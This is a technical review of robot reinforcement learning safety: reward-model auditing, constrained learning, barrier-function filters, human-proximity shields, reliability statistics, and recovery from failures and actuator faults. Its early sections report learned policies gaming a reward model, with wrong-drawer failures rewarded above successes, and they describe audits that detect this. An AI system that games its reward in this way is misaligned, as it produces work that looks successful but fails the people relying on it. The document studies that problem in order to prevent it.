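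Wear builds up over many episodes. If a gripper pad has lost its grip after 50,000 cycles, the next attempt may fail, and the failure is then wrongly attributed to that attempt's movements instead of to weeks of wear. The robot may learn to squeeze harder as a result, which would wear the pad even faster.

When a defect is found further down the line, the correction comes late. If inspection happens two hours after assembly, a robot with a 30-second cycle has already made another 240 parts. A system that retrains in batches can wait for the inspection results, but one that updates every minute will have used the wrong label many times by then. Either way, as with the cracked solder joint, someone has to trace the rejected part to its episode before anyone can correct the label.

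### What better judgement costs

Adding a sensor helps when the missing information is physical. Facet-0's results are the best evidence: memory insertion succeeded about half as often when the researchers removed force and torque from the system's predictions and scores. Adding one requires the sensor itself, calibration, and an engineer's time to decide how much force is acceptable in each phase. Many arms already measure force or motor current, and on those, recording the peak for every episode takes very little extra work. A force sensor would not have helped with the drawers, since the two drawers presumably feel much the same to pull.

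An independent quality test measures the result differently from the reward model. The comparison policies in *CRITICHACK* show how much this can help, but they relied on exact measurements from a simulator. Luo and colleagues also trained a small success classifier on 384 labelled attempts, including some by policies that had already learned to exploit a reward model. On another drawer layout, training against this classifier raised success by 15.8 points without increasing wrong-drawer failures. Training against Robometer raised success by 8.4 points but also raised wrong-drawer failures by 3.8 points.

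The labels came from the simulator. Collecting 384 attempts on a real robot at 30 seconds each would take a little over three hours, plus the time for a person to judge them. A new task would need new labels. A final inspection that uses the same camera and model as the reward will approve the same mistakes, so it is not an independent check.

Of the remedies with direct evidence, the one that takes the least work is to audit failures by type before training. Engineers run the starting policy, sort its failures into types, and compare the reward model's average score for each type with its average for the attempts that type could replace. If a harmful type scores higher, training will probably make it more common. This check was correct in all nine simulated studies in which Luo and colleagues tried it, and they made seven of the predictions before training.

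It also worked on real video. On the starting policy's 120 attempts with the Franka arm, Robometer's scores averaged 0.59 for wrong-drawer failures, 0.34 for successes and 0.10 for all attempts. At 30 seconds each, those 120 attempts would take an hour, and one person could label them in an afternoon. The 5,040 attempts in a training run would take 42 hours.

An audit can only test types of failure that someone has thought to separate and that the starting policy already produces. A fault that occurs once in 1,000 attempts has an 11% chance of appearing in 120 attempts and a 40% chance in 512. If the fault scores highly enough, training can make it common before anyone has seen it. Repeating the audit during training would catch some of these faults, but each repeat would take another hour of robot time and another afternoon of labelling.

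## How far exploration on a real machine can be made safe

Reinforcement learning requires a robot to try actions whose results it cannot yet predict, and on a real machine some of those results are permanent. *Towards cost-effective and safe contact-rich robotic manipulation with reinforcement learning* (Parnada, Qu and colleagues, 2025) gives safety and cost as the two reasons why industry has not widely adopted reinforcement learning for contact tasks. Safe exploration means learning without entering states that cause unacceptable harm. Robots can now do this to a useful degree, but only with information from outside their own trials.

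### What experience alone cannot teach

Suppose a connector's pins bend at some force between 5 and 50 newtons, and a robot has no other information about them. To find that force, it has to press hard enough to bend some pins, for example by pressing a little harder each time. A factory can accept the loss of one connector, but it can't use the same method to find the force that breaks a worker's finger.

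The robot could stop earlier if the pins flexed before they bent, but someone would have to tell it that flexing is a warning. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) calls such prior knowledge crucial for "anticipating danger without learning through harmful trial-and-error". This knowledge can come from a model of how the arm moves, a starting controller that is already safe, demonstrations or a person watching.

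In the talk *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, Puze Liu of the German Research Center for AI sorts the methods by how much engineers know beforehand. The table follows this classification.

| Limits the robot must respect | How the robot moves | What a method can offer |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Known | Safety throughout training |
| Learned | Known | Safety during training in some cases, otherwise only at the end |
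| Learned, as an estimate of risk | Unknown | A safe policy by the end of training |

In the last row, the robot learns to avoid damage partly from damage it causes. People can reduce this damage by staging failures in advance. In *SEVI* (2026), people demonstrate failures and recoveries. A network called a safety critic learns from these how likely an action is to lead to a later violation, such as too much force or entry into a forbidden region. Staging lets people choose how violent the failures are, but the critic has no examples of failures that nobody thought to stage.

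An operator watching the robot can also supply the missing knowledge. In *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026), one person took over only when the robot was about to drop an object or leave its workspace. People need roughly a quarter of a second to react, and an arm moving at 1 m/s covers 25 cm in that time, so human intervention works best for mistakes that develop slowly.

The simplest protection is a virtual box around the workspace. *ENPIRE* (2026) counts leaving the box as a failure and resets the robot automatically. *Task-Space Imitation Guidance for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends an episode once the robot's hand has been outside for several steps in a row, and also scales down the policy's commands. The box protects what is outside it, but the robot can still crush a connector inside it.

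### Limits on average cost

Constrained reinforcement learning gives the robot a cost c_t at each step as well as a reward r_t. Training looks for the policy π that solves

maximise J_r(π) = E[Σ γ^t · r_t], subject to J_c(π) = E[Σ γ^t · c_t] ≤ d

Here E is the average over episodes, γ is the discount factor and d is the permitted average cost. The usual way to solve this is to combine both parts in a single expression, the Lagrangian:

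L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ · (J_c(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

The multiplier λ works like a price on cost. Training changes the policy to raise L, and after each batch of episodes it also adjusts the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + η · (J_c(π) − d))

where η is a step size. If the robot exceeds its limit, the price rises and the next policy is more careful.

The limit applies only to the average. Suppose a bent connector has a cost of 1, everything else has a cost of 0, and d = 0.01. Ignoring discounting, a policy that bends an average of one connector every 100 episodes meets the limit exactly, and will ruin about 100 in 10,000 episodes. Setting d to zero doesn't solve the problem, because training has to estimate the average from a limited number of episodes. A policy that bends 1% of connectors has a 37% chance of getting through 100 episodes without bending any.

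Early training is worse, because λ rises only after the robot has exceeded the limit. Suppose the first policy bends pins in 20% of episodes, and each update, made after 100 episodes, halves the rate. The robot ruins about 39 connectors before the rate falls below 1%. λ can also overshoot, which makes the policy too conservative, and then fall until violations return.

Exploration is safer when it starts from a safe policy. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves for one method that, if the first policy is safe, safety violations stay within a margin throughout training with high probability. If the first policy is unsafe, the violations only decay towards that margin. The margin depends on errors in the robot's estimates, and part of it shrinks as the robot makes more trials per update.

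Experiments show that constraints change a robot's behaviour but do not strictly enforce every limit. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) tested a trained policy in 5,000 simulated episodes and recorded no violation of any hard constraint, but the robot exceeded a soft limit on its body's speed 11.58% of the time. A policy trained without the soft constraints exceeded the knee-torque limit 13.92% of the time, compared with 0.006% for the policy trained with them. *ShieldVLA* (2026) criticises Lagrangian methods for leaving some violations or making robots too cautious. Its alternative, which separates seeking reward in safe situations from recovering near unsafe ones, reduced accumulated safety cost by 57% on average but did not eliminate it.

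Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) argue in *SafeExplorer* that training should minimise a legged robot's falls instead of weighing them against reward, because a fall may damage the robot and nobody can undo it as they could in a simulator.

### Checking every command

A safety filter sits between the policy and the motors and changes any command that would break a limit. One common kind uses a control barrier function, whose value is zero or more as long as the robot can stay within its limits.

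Take an arm moving straight towards a surface. Let d now be the distance to the surface, v the arm's speed towards it, and a the strongest braking that engineers can count on. Stopping takes a distance of v²/(2a), so define

h = d − v²/(2a)

If h is zero or more, the arm can still stop in time. At 1 m/s with braking of 2 m/s², it needs 0.25 m to stop.

The distance shrinks at rate v. If u is the commanded acceleration towards the surface, the speed changes at rate u. Therefore

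dh/dt = −v − v·u/a

The filter requires

dh/dt ≥ −α·h

for some positive number α. This lets h fall quickly when it is large but ever more slowly as it nears zero, so it never becomes negative. Substituting the previous line and solving for u gives the largest acceleration the filter allows:

u ≤ a · (α·h/v − 1)

With α = 5 per second and the arm moving at 1 m/s, the limits are:

| Distance to surface | h | Largest permitted acceleration |
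|---|---|---|
| 0.45 m | 0.20 m | 0 (may keep its speed) |
| 0.35 m | 0.10 m | −1 m/s² |
| 0.25 m | 0 | −2 m/s² (full braking) |

If the policy's command is within the limit, the filter passes it unchanged. When there are many joints and limits, the filter solves a small optimisation problem to find the permitted command closest to the policy's. *Safe Execution of RL Policies Via Acceleration-Based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (2026) uses this approach to keep learned policies within position, speed, torque and collision limits.

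Delay increases the distance the arm needs to stop. If 100 milliseconds pass between measuring the distance and braking, and the arm holds its speed, it travels another 0.1 m and so needs 0.35 m in total. If it is still accelerating at 2 m/s² during the delay, it needs 0.47 m.

The derivation makes no assumption about how the policy chooses its commands, so the same filter works for a random policy on the first day and a retrained one a year later. But the filter depends on the values of d, v, a and the delay. If a heavy part reduces the available braking to 1.5 m/s², the stopping distance rises from 0.25 to 0.33 m, and a filter that still uses the old value brakes too late.

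A related method, ATACOM, builds the limits into the set of actions the policy can choose, so that each choice moves the robot along a limit or away from it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold* (2024), by Liu and colleagues, tested it on a simulated arm playing air hockey. With an accurate model of the arm's top speed, the robot broke a limit in 0.1% of training episodes, mainly because the controller acted only 50 times a second and the arm did not follow its commands exactly. Overestimating the top speed led to more violations, while underestimating it generally led to fewer but made the robot play worse.

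Robohub's *Robot reinforcement learning* (2021), an account by some of the same researchers, points out that safety at each step does not guarantee safety in the long run. An animal can avoid each predator in turn and still end up surrounded. In one simulation, a robot had to reach a target among ten obstacles that moved at up to 1.5 times its top speed. It succeeded 87% of the time when given their exact velocities and 58% of the time when it had to estimate them.

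Schäfer, Rehrl and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Ideas from Model Predictive Control*, combine reinforcement learning with model predictive control to keep hard limits while the robot is still learning. Model predictive control uses a model to plan several steps within stated limits, carries out the first step and then plans again. Schäfer, Rehrl and Huber (2026), in *Integrating Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, address the same problem on a helicopter system that moves about a single axis.

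For complicated machines, engineers may be unable to write down h, so researchers train a network to approximate it. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) did this for 15 systems and measured how often each learned barrier marked an unsafe state as safe, an error that lets dangerous commands through a filter relying on that barrier. Training on the physical equations alone failed on several of the systems, including a landing rocket.

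Interventions can also distort learning. Daneshmand and colleagues point out that when a recovery policy takes over, the recorded episode mixes the behaviour of two controllers, which biases the updates unless training corrects for it.

### Moving near people

Unlike a fixed surface, a person may reach towards the robot at any moment, so reachability analysis calculates every place the person could occupy within a given time.

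Thumm and Althoff (2022), in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, assume that no human joint moves faster than 2 m/s, a figure they take from a safety standard, and that sensors locate every joint within a known error. Their policy chooses a new target for the arm about every 200 milliseconds. A separate program, which they call a shield, checks the motion every 4 milliseconds:

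1. The arm starts at rest, which counts as safe.
2. Before the arm takes the next short piece of its planned path, the shield looks for a stopping movement that could follow it.
3. The shield checks that the arm would come to rest before any part of it could meet any place the person could have reached.
4. If the check succeeds, the arm takes the next piece. If it fails, the arm carries out the stopping movement that passed the previous check.

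Since the arm always has a verified way to stop, this argument holds for any length of time and any policy, including the random actions that training begins with.

The shield has to keep the arm at a distance because the arm cannot stop instantly. With the braking limits in the experiment, a joint turning at its top speed of 2 radians per second needs about 0.225 seconds to stop. A hand moving at 2 m/s covers 45 cm in that time, and the shield must also allow for sensor error and the arm's own movement.

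The tests took place only in simulation, using a recording of a real person working at a table. Each training run lasted 6,000 episodes. Without the shield, the robot hit the person while moving in about 20% of them, but with the shield it never did. By the end of training, both versions reached their targets about 65% of the time. In a second task, where the person blocked the direct route, only the shielded robot learned to go around.

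In about 10% of the shielded robot's episodes, the simulated person walked into the stationary arm, and the researchers counted this contact as safe. The guarantee does not cover a person who moves faster than 2 m/s, for example by stumbling, or one the sensors miss.

A robot that must stop before any contact can be very slow in a shared workspace. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) therefore allows contact with a moving robot if its kinetic energy is below the pain and injury thresholds for the body part it could touch. Kinetic energy is proportional to the square of speed, so halving the robot's speed cuts its energy to a quarter. With this framework, the robot worked faster than with earlier methods while staying within the contact limits.

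### Expanding a known safe region

Engineers may have a cautious policy that works but no accurate model of what would happen if the robot moved faster. In that case, the robot can start with safe behaviour and extend it gradually. The classical tool is a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the result of an untried action and also how uncertain the prediction is. With μ(z) as the prediction for an action z, σ(z) as its uncertainty and f(z) as the true result, the guarantee has the form

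|f(z) − μ(z)| ≤ β · σ(z) for every z, with probability at least 1 − δ

The robot tries an action only if the worst result within these bounds is acceptable. Say the limit is 8 newtons, and the robot has so far approached a connector at 10 mm/s. For 15 mm/s, the model predicts 6.5 newtons, give or take 1, so the robot may try it. For 20 mm/s, it predicts 7.5, give or take 2, so that speed is ruled out for now. After the robot tries 15 mm/s and measures 6.2 newtons, the prediction for 20 mm/s changes to 7.0, give or take 0.8, so the robot may try that speed too.

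The reasoning depends on the result changing smoothly with the action, and engineers must set β by assuming how smooth that change is. If a connector holds up to 17 mm/s and then snaps, earlier measurements may give no warning.

Safe exploration can also miss some good solutions. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that its method finds a nearly optimal policy, but only among those that the robot can reach through a continuous series of safe policies. A robot that starts by passing an obstacle on the left will never discover that the right side is faster if every policy in between leads to a collision.

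Wendl and colleagues use neural networks to apply the same idea to more complicated tasks. Their system, SOOPER, has a cost budget for each episode. Before each action, it adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the further cost if the robot takes the action and then follows the cautious policy. If the budget is 10 and the cost so far is 4, the learning policy continues when the estimate is 5. When the estimate is 7, the total would be 11, so the cautious policy takes over.

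The proof bounds the expected cost of every episode during learning, as long as the model's uncertainty estimates are right and the cautious policy is safe. A single episode could still end in an expensive crash. Wendl and colleagues leave limits on particular states to future work.

### When the robot has to touch things

Inserting a peg requires contact, so a filter that keeps the arm away from surfaces is no use. *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks*, a survey by Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2025), defines safety in such tasks through a force envelope, which can limit how large the force is, how fast it rises and how long it lasts, with different values for each phase of the task. Facet-0, for example, has separate force limits for seating a processor and closing its socket.

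Compliance, which makes the arm yield when it meets resistance, helps keep forces inside the envelope. If a controller imitates a spring of stiffness K, an arm resting against a surface with its target a distance x beneath that surface pushes with a force of K·x. When the target is 10 mm deep, the force is 10 newtons at a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre and 2 newtons at 200 newtons per metre. Engineers can therefore limit the steady force by limiting how far ahead of the arm a policy may place its target.

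When an arm with effective mass m first hits a surface of stiffness k at speed v, the peak force is about v·√(k·m), ignoring any yielding. For 5 kg, 50,000 newtons per metre and 0.1 m/s, the force peaks at 50 newtons after about 16 milliseconds. A policy that makes ten decisions a second can't respond in time, so the robot has to approach slowly or have less moving mass.

A policy that can change the stiffness creates another hazard, because stiffening a compressed virtual spring adds energy to it. Suppose the arm is pressing on a part with its virtual spring compressed by 10 mm, and the policy raises the stiffness from 200 to 1,000 newtons per metre. This adds 0.04 joules, enough to accelerate a 5 kg arm to about 0.13 m/s if the part gives way. Some controllers therefore track how much energy they may still add, called an "energy tank", and stop raising the stiffness when the tank is empty.

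Heng Zhang, the survey's first author, developed several of these ideas in a doctoral thesis, *Towards Safe Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which combines a safety critic, a recovery policy and adjustable stiffness. A later version of the method separates learning the task from learning safety, so that a fast safety critic can intervene without waiting for the slower task policy. In simulation and on real robots, these methods reduced excessive forces and raised success rates.

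*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (Padalkar, 2026), another doctoral thesis, restricts where the robot explores. One of its methods adds more random movement where human demonstrations vary more, so the robot experiments little where people always move the same way, for example just above a hole. The thesis's methods led to less spilled liquid, fewer collisions, lower forces and fewer training episodes than ordinary reinforcement learning.

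Engineers can also train the yielding layer. *Learning Reflexive Behavior for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026) places a learned reflex below the main policy. If the policy's target is deep inside a box that the robot is squeezing, the reflex moves the target back towards the surface. Training penalises excessive force, which makes this correction likely, whereas a fixed bound on K·x limits the steady force whatever the policy has learned.

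### Results on real machines

The longest of these hardware experiments is the air hockey test by Liu and colleagues. A KUKA arm had to hit a puck into a goal while respecting 21 limits on its joints, its height above the table and its distance from the edges. Its policy scored in 87% of simulated attempts but only 12% of real ones. The researchers then let the arm practise for 3,000 episodes, about 24 hours, while a second robot put the puck back. Success rose to 71%. They tested the policy every 500 episodes, and the largest violation of the limits in any test was close to zero, even after the first 500, when the robot was playing worse than at the start. Learning from scratch on the real arm would have taken over 100 hours.

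This result depends on the table being fixed, engineers being able to write down all the limits, and nobody reaching across while the arm is moving.

Wendl and colleagues trained a remote-controlled race car to reach a goal behind three tyres. The car made 60 decisions a second and started with a policy from a simulator. Across five training runs, the average cost stayed within the limit throughout, and the final reward was about twice that of the starting policy. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports a similar result for a race car over three runs, with the energy lost in collisions as the cost. A version that ignored the model's uncertainty had higher costs during training. Both projects used groups of neural networks on the car, and the networks' uncertainty estimates may not meet the conditions of the proofs.

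Filters that depend on cameras and learned predictions do less well. *WAtcher* (2026) set up 60 hazardous scenes for a UR7e arm, such as a bottle in its path or a cup near the edge of a table, and 60 similar scenes without the hazard. Its guard predicts what will happen next and can stop the policy's planned movement.

| Protection | Hazardous outcomes in 60 scenes | False alarms in 60 safe scenes |
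|---|---|---|
| None | 43 | – |
| Check based on a depth camera | 19 | 9 |
| Guard trained on real data only | 23 | 12 |
| Guard trained on simulated data only | 25 | 7 |
| Full guard | 6 | 3 |

The guard prevented most of the accidents, and the robot completed its task in 44 of the hazardous scenes instead of 18. But accidents still happened in 6 of 60 scenes, or 10%, and with so few scenes the true rate could be from about 4% to 20%. That may be acceptable if the accidents only damage cups, but not if they injure people's hands.

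A robot can also have few violations because it is hardly doing anything. In a hardware test of removing a bar from a cluttered space, *Safety-aware Skill Adaptation for Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Environments* (2026) found that one comparison method had very few collisions in ten episodes, but it had avoided the crowded areas and never removed the bar.

### Three million hours without a failure

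Suppose a robot works for N hours without a dangerous failure. If such failures occur at random at a constant rate of r per hour, the chance of seeing none is e^(−rN). The highest rate that still has a 5% chance of producing a clean record satisfies

e^(−r·N) = 0.05, so r = ln(20)/N ≈ 3/N

Even with no failures in the 24 hours of air hockey, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate would be 3/24 per hour, or one failure every eight hours.

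To show that its rate of dangerous failures is below one in a million per hour, the robot must run for about three million hours without one, which is some 340 years of continuous work. If one failure occurs during the test, it needs about 4.7 million hours. The target is reasonable, because if all five million of the world's industrial robots were running and failed at that rate, there would be about five dangerous failures an hour.

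A fleet of a thousand robots could collect three million hours in about four months, while the 16 robots in *Learning while Deploying* would need 21 years. The hours can be pooled only if the robots run the same policy in conditions like those of later use, so strictly the count restarts at zero after every retraining. With weekly updates, a thousand robots collect 168,000 hours per version, and a week without failures shows only that the failure rate is below about one per 56,000 hours. Robots that share a policy also share its faults, so a new kind of packaging could make the whole fleet fail on the same morning. A model of independent random failures doesn't allow for this.

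Collecting this evidence with a fleet also exposes people and equipment to the risk. If the true rate is one dangerous failure per 10,000 robot-hours, a fleet of a thousand robots will have one about every ten hours.

Simulation avoids that exposure. A million virtual robots running at normal speed would accumulate three million hours in three hours. Simulation can also replace much of the dangerous early practice. Ma and colleagues did all their exploration in simulation, and the resulting policies pushed less hard on real parts when the estimated position of the hole was wrong. *OopsieVerse* (2026) adds simulated damage to the training signal. In a task that involved moving a cup of water, this raised the share of attempts that were both successful and safe from 20% to 100%.

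But simulated hours measure the simulator's failure rate. Suppose a real cable snags dangerously once in 10,000 hours and the simulator doesn't model the cable. Three million simulated hours without a failure would suggest a rate at least 100 times lower than the real one. Running the simulation for longer cannot reveal the cable, so engineers still need real trials to find what the simulator leaves out.

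For the cases it covers, a formal proof doesn't depend on hours of failure-free testing. The barrier for the approaching arm holds even for commands that were never tested. But a proof that the force stays below 8 newtons doesn't protect pins that bend at 6, and no proof can cover a harm that nobody has expressed in terms the robot can measure.

The assumptions behind a proof also need evidence. Someone has to show that the brakes slow the robot at 2 m/s², that the delay stays below 100 milliseconds and that the sensors don't miss a person. The 3/N rule applies to these components too, but they don't change when the policy does, so their operating hours can accumulate across many versions of the policy and many customers' robots. Three million hours is therefore realistic for a brake, but not for a policy that changes every week.

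## Recovering from failed actions and broken parts

Limits and filters reduce damage, but a robot will still drop and jam parts, and its own motors and sensors will wear out. Robotics papers use the word "recovery" for dealing with both problems. Task recovery means returning the task to a state from which the robot can continue after it drops or jams a part. The robot itself still works normally, so trying again may be enough. Fault tolerance means continuing to work despite a fault such as a weak motor, a loose gripper or a drifting sensor, which can spoil every later movement and which trying again won't repair.

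### Telling a jam from a weak motor

A jam and a weak motor can look alike, because in both cases the arm moves less than its controller commanded. If the controller commands 2 degrees at the elbow and the joint turns only 1.2, the robot can back away and repeat the movement in free space. If the elbow then turns the full 2 degrees, something was blocking it. If it again turns only 1.2, the fault is in the robot. A motor that has lost torque may pass this test with an empty gripper, so the robot should repeat it with a known weight.

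To check for sensor drift, the robot can touch a fixed point on the bench and compare the reading with the recorded position. It can detect a loose gripper only by tracking slips over many parts, since any single part can slip even from a sound gripper.

*Uncovering Vulnerability of Vision-Language-Action Models under Joint-Level Physical Faults* (2026) points out that a joint fault can change a robot's motion while the policy's commands stay the same. A failure monitor that reads only those commands could therefore miss the fault until the task visibly goes wrong.

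The effect of a faulty sensor depends heavily on which program uses the reading. In simulated tests, *LIBERO-RIG* (2026) gave a VLA completely false readings of its arm's position, and the VLA still succeeded 97% of the time, presumably because its cameras showed the arm. But errors of 2 cm in the low-level controller's position estimate cut success from 96% to 47%.

### Backing up and trying again

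The simplest form of task recovery is Neuromeka's rule of pulling a stuck cable back a few millimetres and trying again. *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (Landeg and Tambe, 2026) applies the same idea to VLAs without retraining them. When a failure monitor similar to *SAFE* raises an alarm, a controller moves the arm back along its recent path, usually for 25 to 150 steps, and then lets the VLA continue.

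The controller reverses the movements the arm actually made, because reversing the commands would "undo" movements that an obstacle had blocked. It does not put objects back, and if it backs up past a grasp, it reopens the gripper.

In simulation, this raised the success rates of three VLAs on LIBERO's longer tasks by 1.6 to 7.4 percentage points under the same time limit. But with a lower threshold and longer retreats, one VLA's success rate was 92.8%, compared with 94.7% without recovery.

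Landeg and Tambe explain the risk with a simple formula. If S is the percentage of episodes that succeed without help and F the percentage that fail, recovery changes the success rate by

c · F − b · S

where c is the fraction of failures it rescues and b is the fraction of successes it spoils. On the easiest tasks, one VLA already succeeded 99.2% of the time. Rescuing every failure would add only 0.8 points, and spoiling 1% of the successes would cost 0.99. Recovery therefore helps most when the policy is poor, and a good policy needs a very accurate monitor.

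### Acting before the failure

A robot can also switch to a recovery policy when it predicts trouble. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, trained one policy to do the task and another to reduce risk. Its safety critic estimates risk with a formula much like the one HIL-SERL uses for value:

Q_risk(s, a) = c + (1 − c) · γ_risk · Q_risk(s′, a′)

Here c is 1 if the robot has already broken a limit and 0 otherwise, s′ and a′ are the next situation and action, and γ_risk is a discount factor. With γ_risk = 0.9, a collision that is certain to happen in 11 steps has a risk of 0.9^11, or about 0.31. If the threshold is 0.3, the recovery policy takes over 11 steps before the collision.

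To keep these interventions from distorting training, Recovery RL records the task policy's proposed action and what happened next, so the task policy learns that dangerous proposals lead to a detour. Without this step, the robot rarely completed its task.

The researchers tested the method on six simulated tasks and on a surgical robot that had to bring its tip within 2 mm of a target without touching obstacles. They measured the ratio of successes to violations, adding one to each count to avoid dividing by zero. Over three training runs on the surgical robot, the ratio was about three times that of the next best method. In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when violations occurred. The critic had detected the danger, but either it did so too late or the recovery policy could not get the robot to safety. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest using the critic's warning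 to call a person instead.

*Failure-Aware RL* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to policies that already work and practise on a real robot to improve. It counts only failures that need a person to step in, such as a broken object or a ball that has rolled out of reach. Before practice begins, people steer the robot to record successful attempts, failures, and escapes from near-failures, which takes 30 to 60 minutes per task. A world model learns to predict failures a few steps ahead. During practice, a recovery policy trained on the escapes takes over whenever the predicted risk is too high.

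On a Franka arm, the researchers ran 50 practice episodes on each of three tasks: pushing a fragile object around a wall, pushing an object past a moving obstacle, and kicking a ball on uneven turf. The number of time steps in a failed state was 73.1% lower than in practice without recovery, though one failure could span several time steps. In simulation, the number of failed episodes fell by an average of 43.6%.

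Li and colleagues also report that the robot's average return was 11.3% higher after practice than before. Without recovery, the return rose by about 15%, though from a lower starting point. The experiment is good evidence that recovery made practice less destructive, but it doesn't show that the robot learned faster.

Many "recovery" methods, including Recovery RL, mostly prevent failures, so the name is misleading. A robot that has already dropped a part needs a different method.

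### Choosing a repair

Backing up is little use if the object has moved or the camera cannot see it. Wen and colleagues' system therefore compares three options: continuing with the VLA's plan, moving the camera and getting a new plan from the VLA, or grasping the object again with an ordinary motion planner. A world model predicts the scene 64 control steps ahead for each option, and the robot chooses the option with the most predicted progress.

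In simulation, the researchers either hid the target object behind a pillar or shifted it by 4 cm. Always grasping again raised success on shifted objects from 10% to 33% but reduced it on hidden ones from 17% to 10%. Letting the world model choose between the options gave 33% on shifted objects and 27% on hidden ones, or 18 successes in 60 episodes. Trying every option from the same simulated state and keeping whichever made the most progress succeeded in only 19, so improving the repairs themselves would now help more than improving how the robot chooses among them. On a real two-armed robot, the method improved success at both moving a sponge and inserting a can, whether the view was clear or restricted, with 30 trials in each of the four settings. Comparing the options takes about 1.4 seconds, plus the time to move the camera.

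*Back to the Familiar Future* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses a VLA to generate 12 images of predicted later stages before the task starts. If something goes wrong, a small network selects one of these images as a goal, and the VLA moves the arm towards it from its current position.

The table gives success rates without and with recovery, all in simulation. SmolVLA, π0.5 and π0-FAST are the VLAs that Landeg and Tambe tested.

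| Method | Attempts per version | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landeg and Tambe, SmolVLA | 2,500 on 10 long tasks | 61.0% | 68.4% |
| Landeg and Tambe, π0.5 | 2,500 on 10 long tasks | 94.7% | 96.3% |
| Landeg and Tambe, π0-FAST | 2,500 on 10 long tasks | 85.3% | 92.4% |
| Wen and colleagues | 60 disturbed, on 5 tasks | 13.3% | 30.0% |
| Shin and colleagues, told when the failure occurs | 480 disturbed | 56.3% | 74.0% |
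| Shin and colleagues, detecting the failure | 480 disturbed | 56.3% | 64.4% |

The last two rows differ only in how recovery starts. More than half the benefit disappeared when the robot had to detect the failure itself.

A robot can also get stuck when its controller and a safety correction keep counteracting each other. *Learning from Runtime Feedback through Failure-Bank Self-Evolution for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Cui, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated robot reaching for an onion between bottles. A safety filter kept steering the gripper away from the bottles, and so away from the onion, while the VLA model kept steering it back until time ran out. Across ten tasks, adding the filter reduced unwanted contact but cut average success from 66.0% to 49.1%. When the researchers instead used the filter's suggestions as training data, success rose to 74.5% and unwanted contact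 fell by nearly as much as it had with the filter.

### Continuing with a damaged robot

Operators usually stop a faulty robot and repair it. Repairs are expensive if the robot is on another planet or inside a damaged reactor, and much of the early research on adapting to damage was meant for robots in such places.

Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *Robots that can adapt like animals*, gave a six-legged robot a way to find a new gait without diagnosing what had broken. It works in four steps:

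1. Before deployment, a computer simulates the undamaged robot and builds a map of about 13,000 gaits, which differ in how much they use each leg. The map records how fast each gait should be.
2. When the real robot slows down, it tries the most promising gait on the map and measures its speed.
3. A Gaussian process, the statistical model also used in safe exploration, updates the predictions for that gait and similar ones. If a gait that relies on the left middle leg fails, the predictions for other gaits that rely on that leg fall too.
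4. The robot stops searching when a gait reaches 90% of the best speed still predicted for any gait.

The undamaged robot walked at 0.32 m/s with a gait found in this way. The table gives median speeds after damage.

| Damage | Standard gait | After adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 m/s | 0.24 m/s |
| One leg without power | 0.03 m/s | 0.22 m/s |
| One leg missing | 0.04 m/s | 0.21 m/s |
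| Two legs missing | 0.05 m/s | 0.17 m/s |

The robot regained between about half and three quarters of its speed, typically after 66 seconds and eight trials. An arm with eight joints, tested on dropping a ball into a bin with 14 kinds of damage, usually adapted in under 30 seconds. *Reset-free Trial-and-Error Learning for Robot Damage Recovery* (Chatzilygeroudis, Vassiliades and Mouret, 2016) extended the idea to robots that adapt while continuing their task among obstacles, so nobody has to return them to a starting point.

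Recent methods do the trial and error in simulation beforehand, so the robot can adjust while it works. *CAPABLE* (Khoshnazar, Dehghani Tezerjani and colleagues, 2026) compares each joint's commands with its movements over the last 16 control steps. One network uses this comparison to estimate how much the joint can still do, and a second adds a small correction to the VLA's command. The first network treats all the joints alike, so what it learns from a fault in one joint can apply to another.

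They tested this by locking a joint that had never failed in training. Average success across 28 simulated tasks rose from 24.8% to 59.3%, with 300 attempts at each task in each of three training runs. They also demonstrated recovery on a real Franka arm whose joints they locked through software.

Partial weakness is harder to spot than a locked joint. In *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation*, estimates of joint strength raised success at opening a cabinet drawer from 59.6% to 72.6%. The largest gain was in stacking cubes, where success rose from 12.2% to 27.4%. The robot could still fail in nearly three quarters of stacking attempts, which may be acceptable on Mars but not in a factory with a technician nearby.

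### Adapting to a fault that needs repair

Motors weaken temporarily when they get hot. *Test-Time Adaptation of Manipulation Policies Under Actuator Degradation* (Sagar and Senanayake, 2026) uses each motor's temperature, current and voltage to correct a policy's commands, often by making them larger. On a real arm with heated motors, this improved success by 10–15%. In a simulated test where the motors behaved differently from the model used in training, the success rate was 25.6% without correction and 31.8% with it. A simple formula that divided each command by the motor's assumed remaining strength did almost as well, at 30.6%.

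The formula shows how long adaptation can hide a fault. Let a be a command, as a fraction of the largest the robot accepts, and let ρ be the fraction of its normal effect that the motor can still produce. The corrected command is a/ρ, but it cannot exceed 1. The resulting motion is therefore

ρ · min(1, a/ρ) = min(ρ, a)

If a task never needs a command above 0.6, the corrected robot works perfectly until the motor drops below 60% of its full strength, then starts to fail. Anyone watching only the success rate would see no warning while the motor lost the first 40% of its strength, whereas an uncorrected robot would have become visibly worse much earlier.

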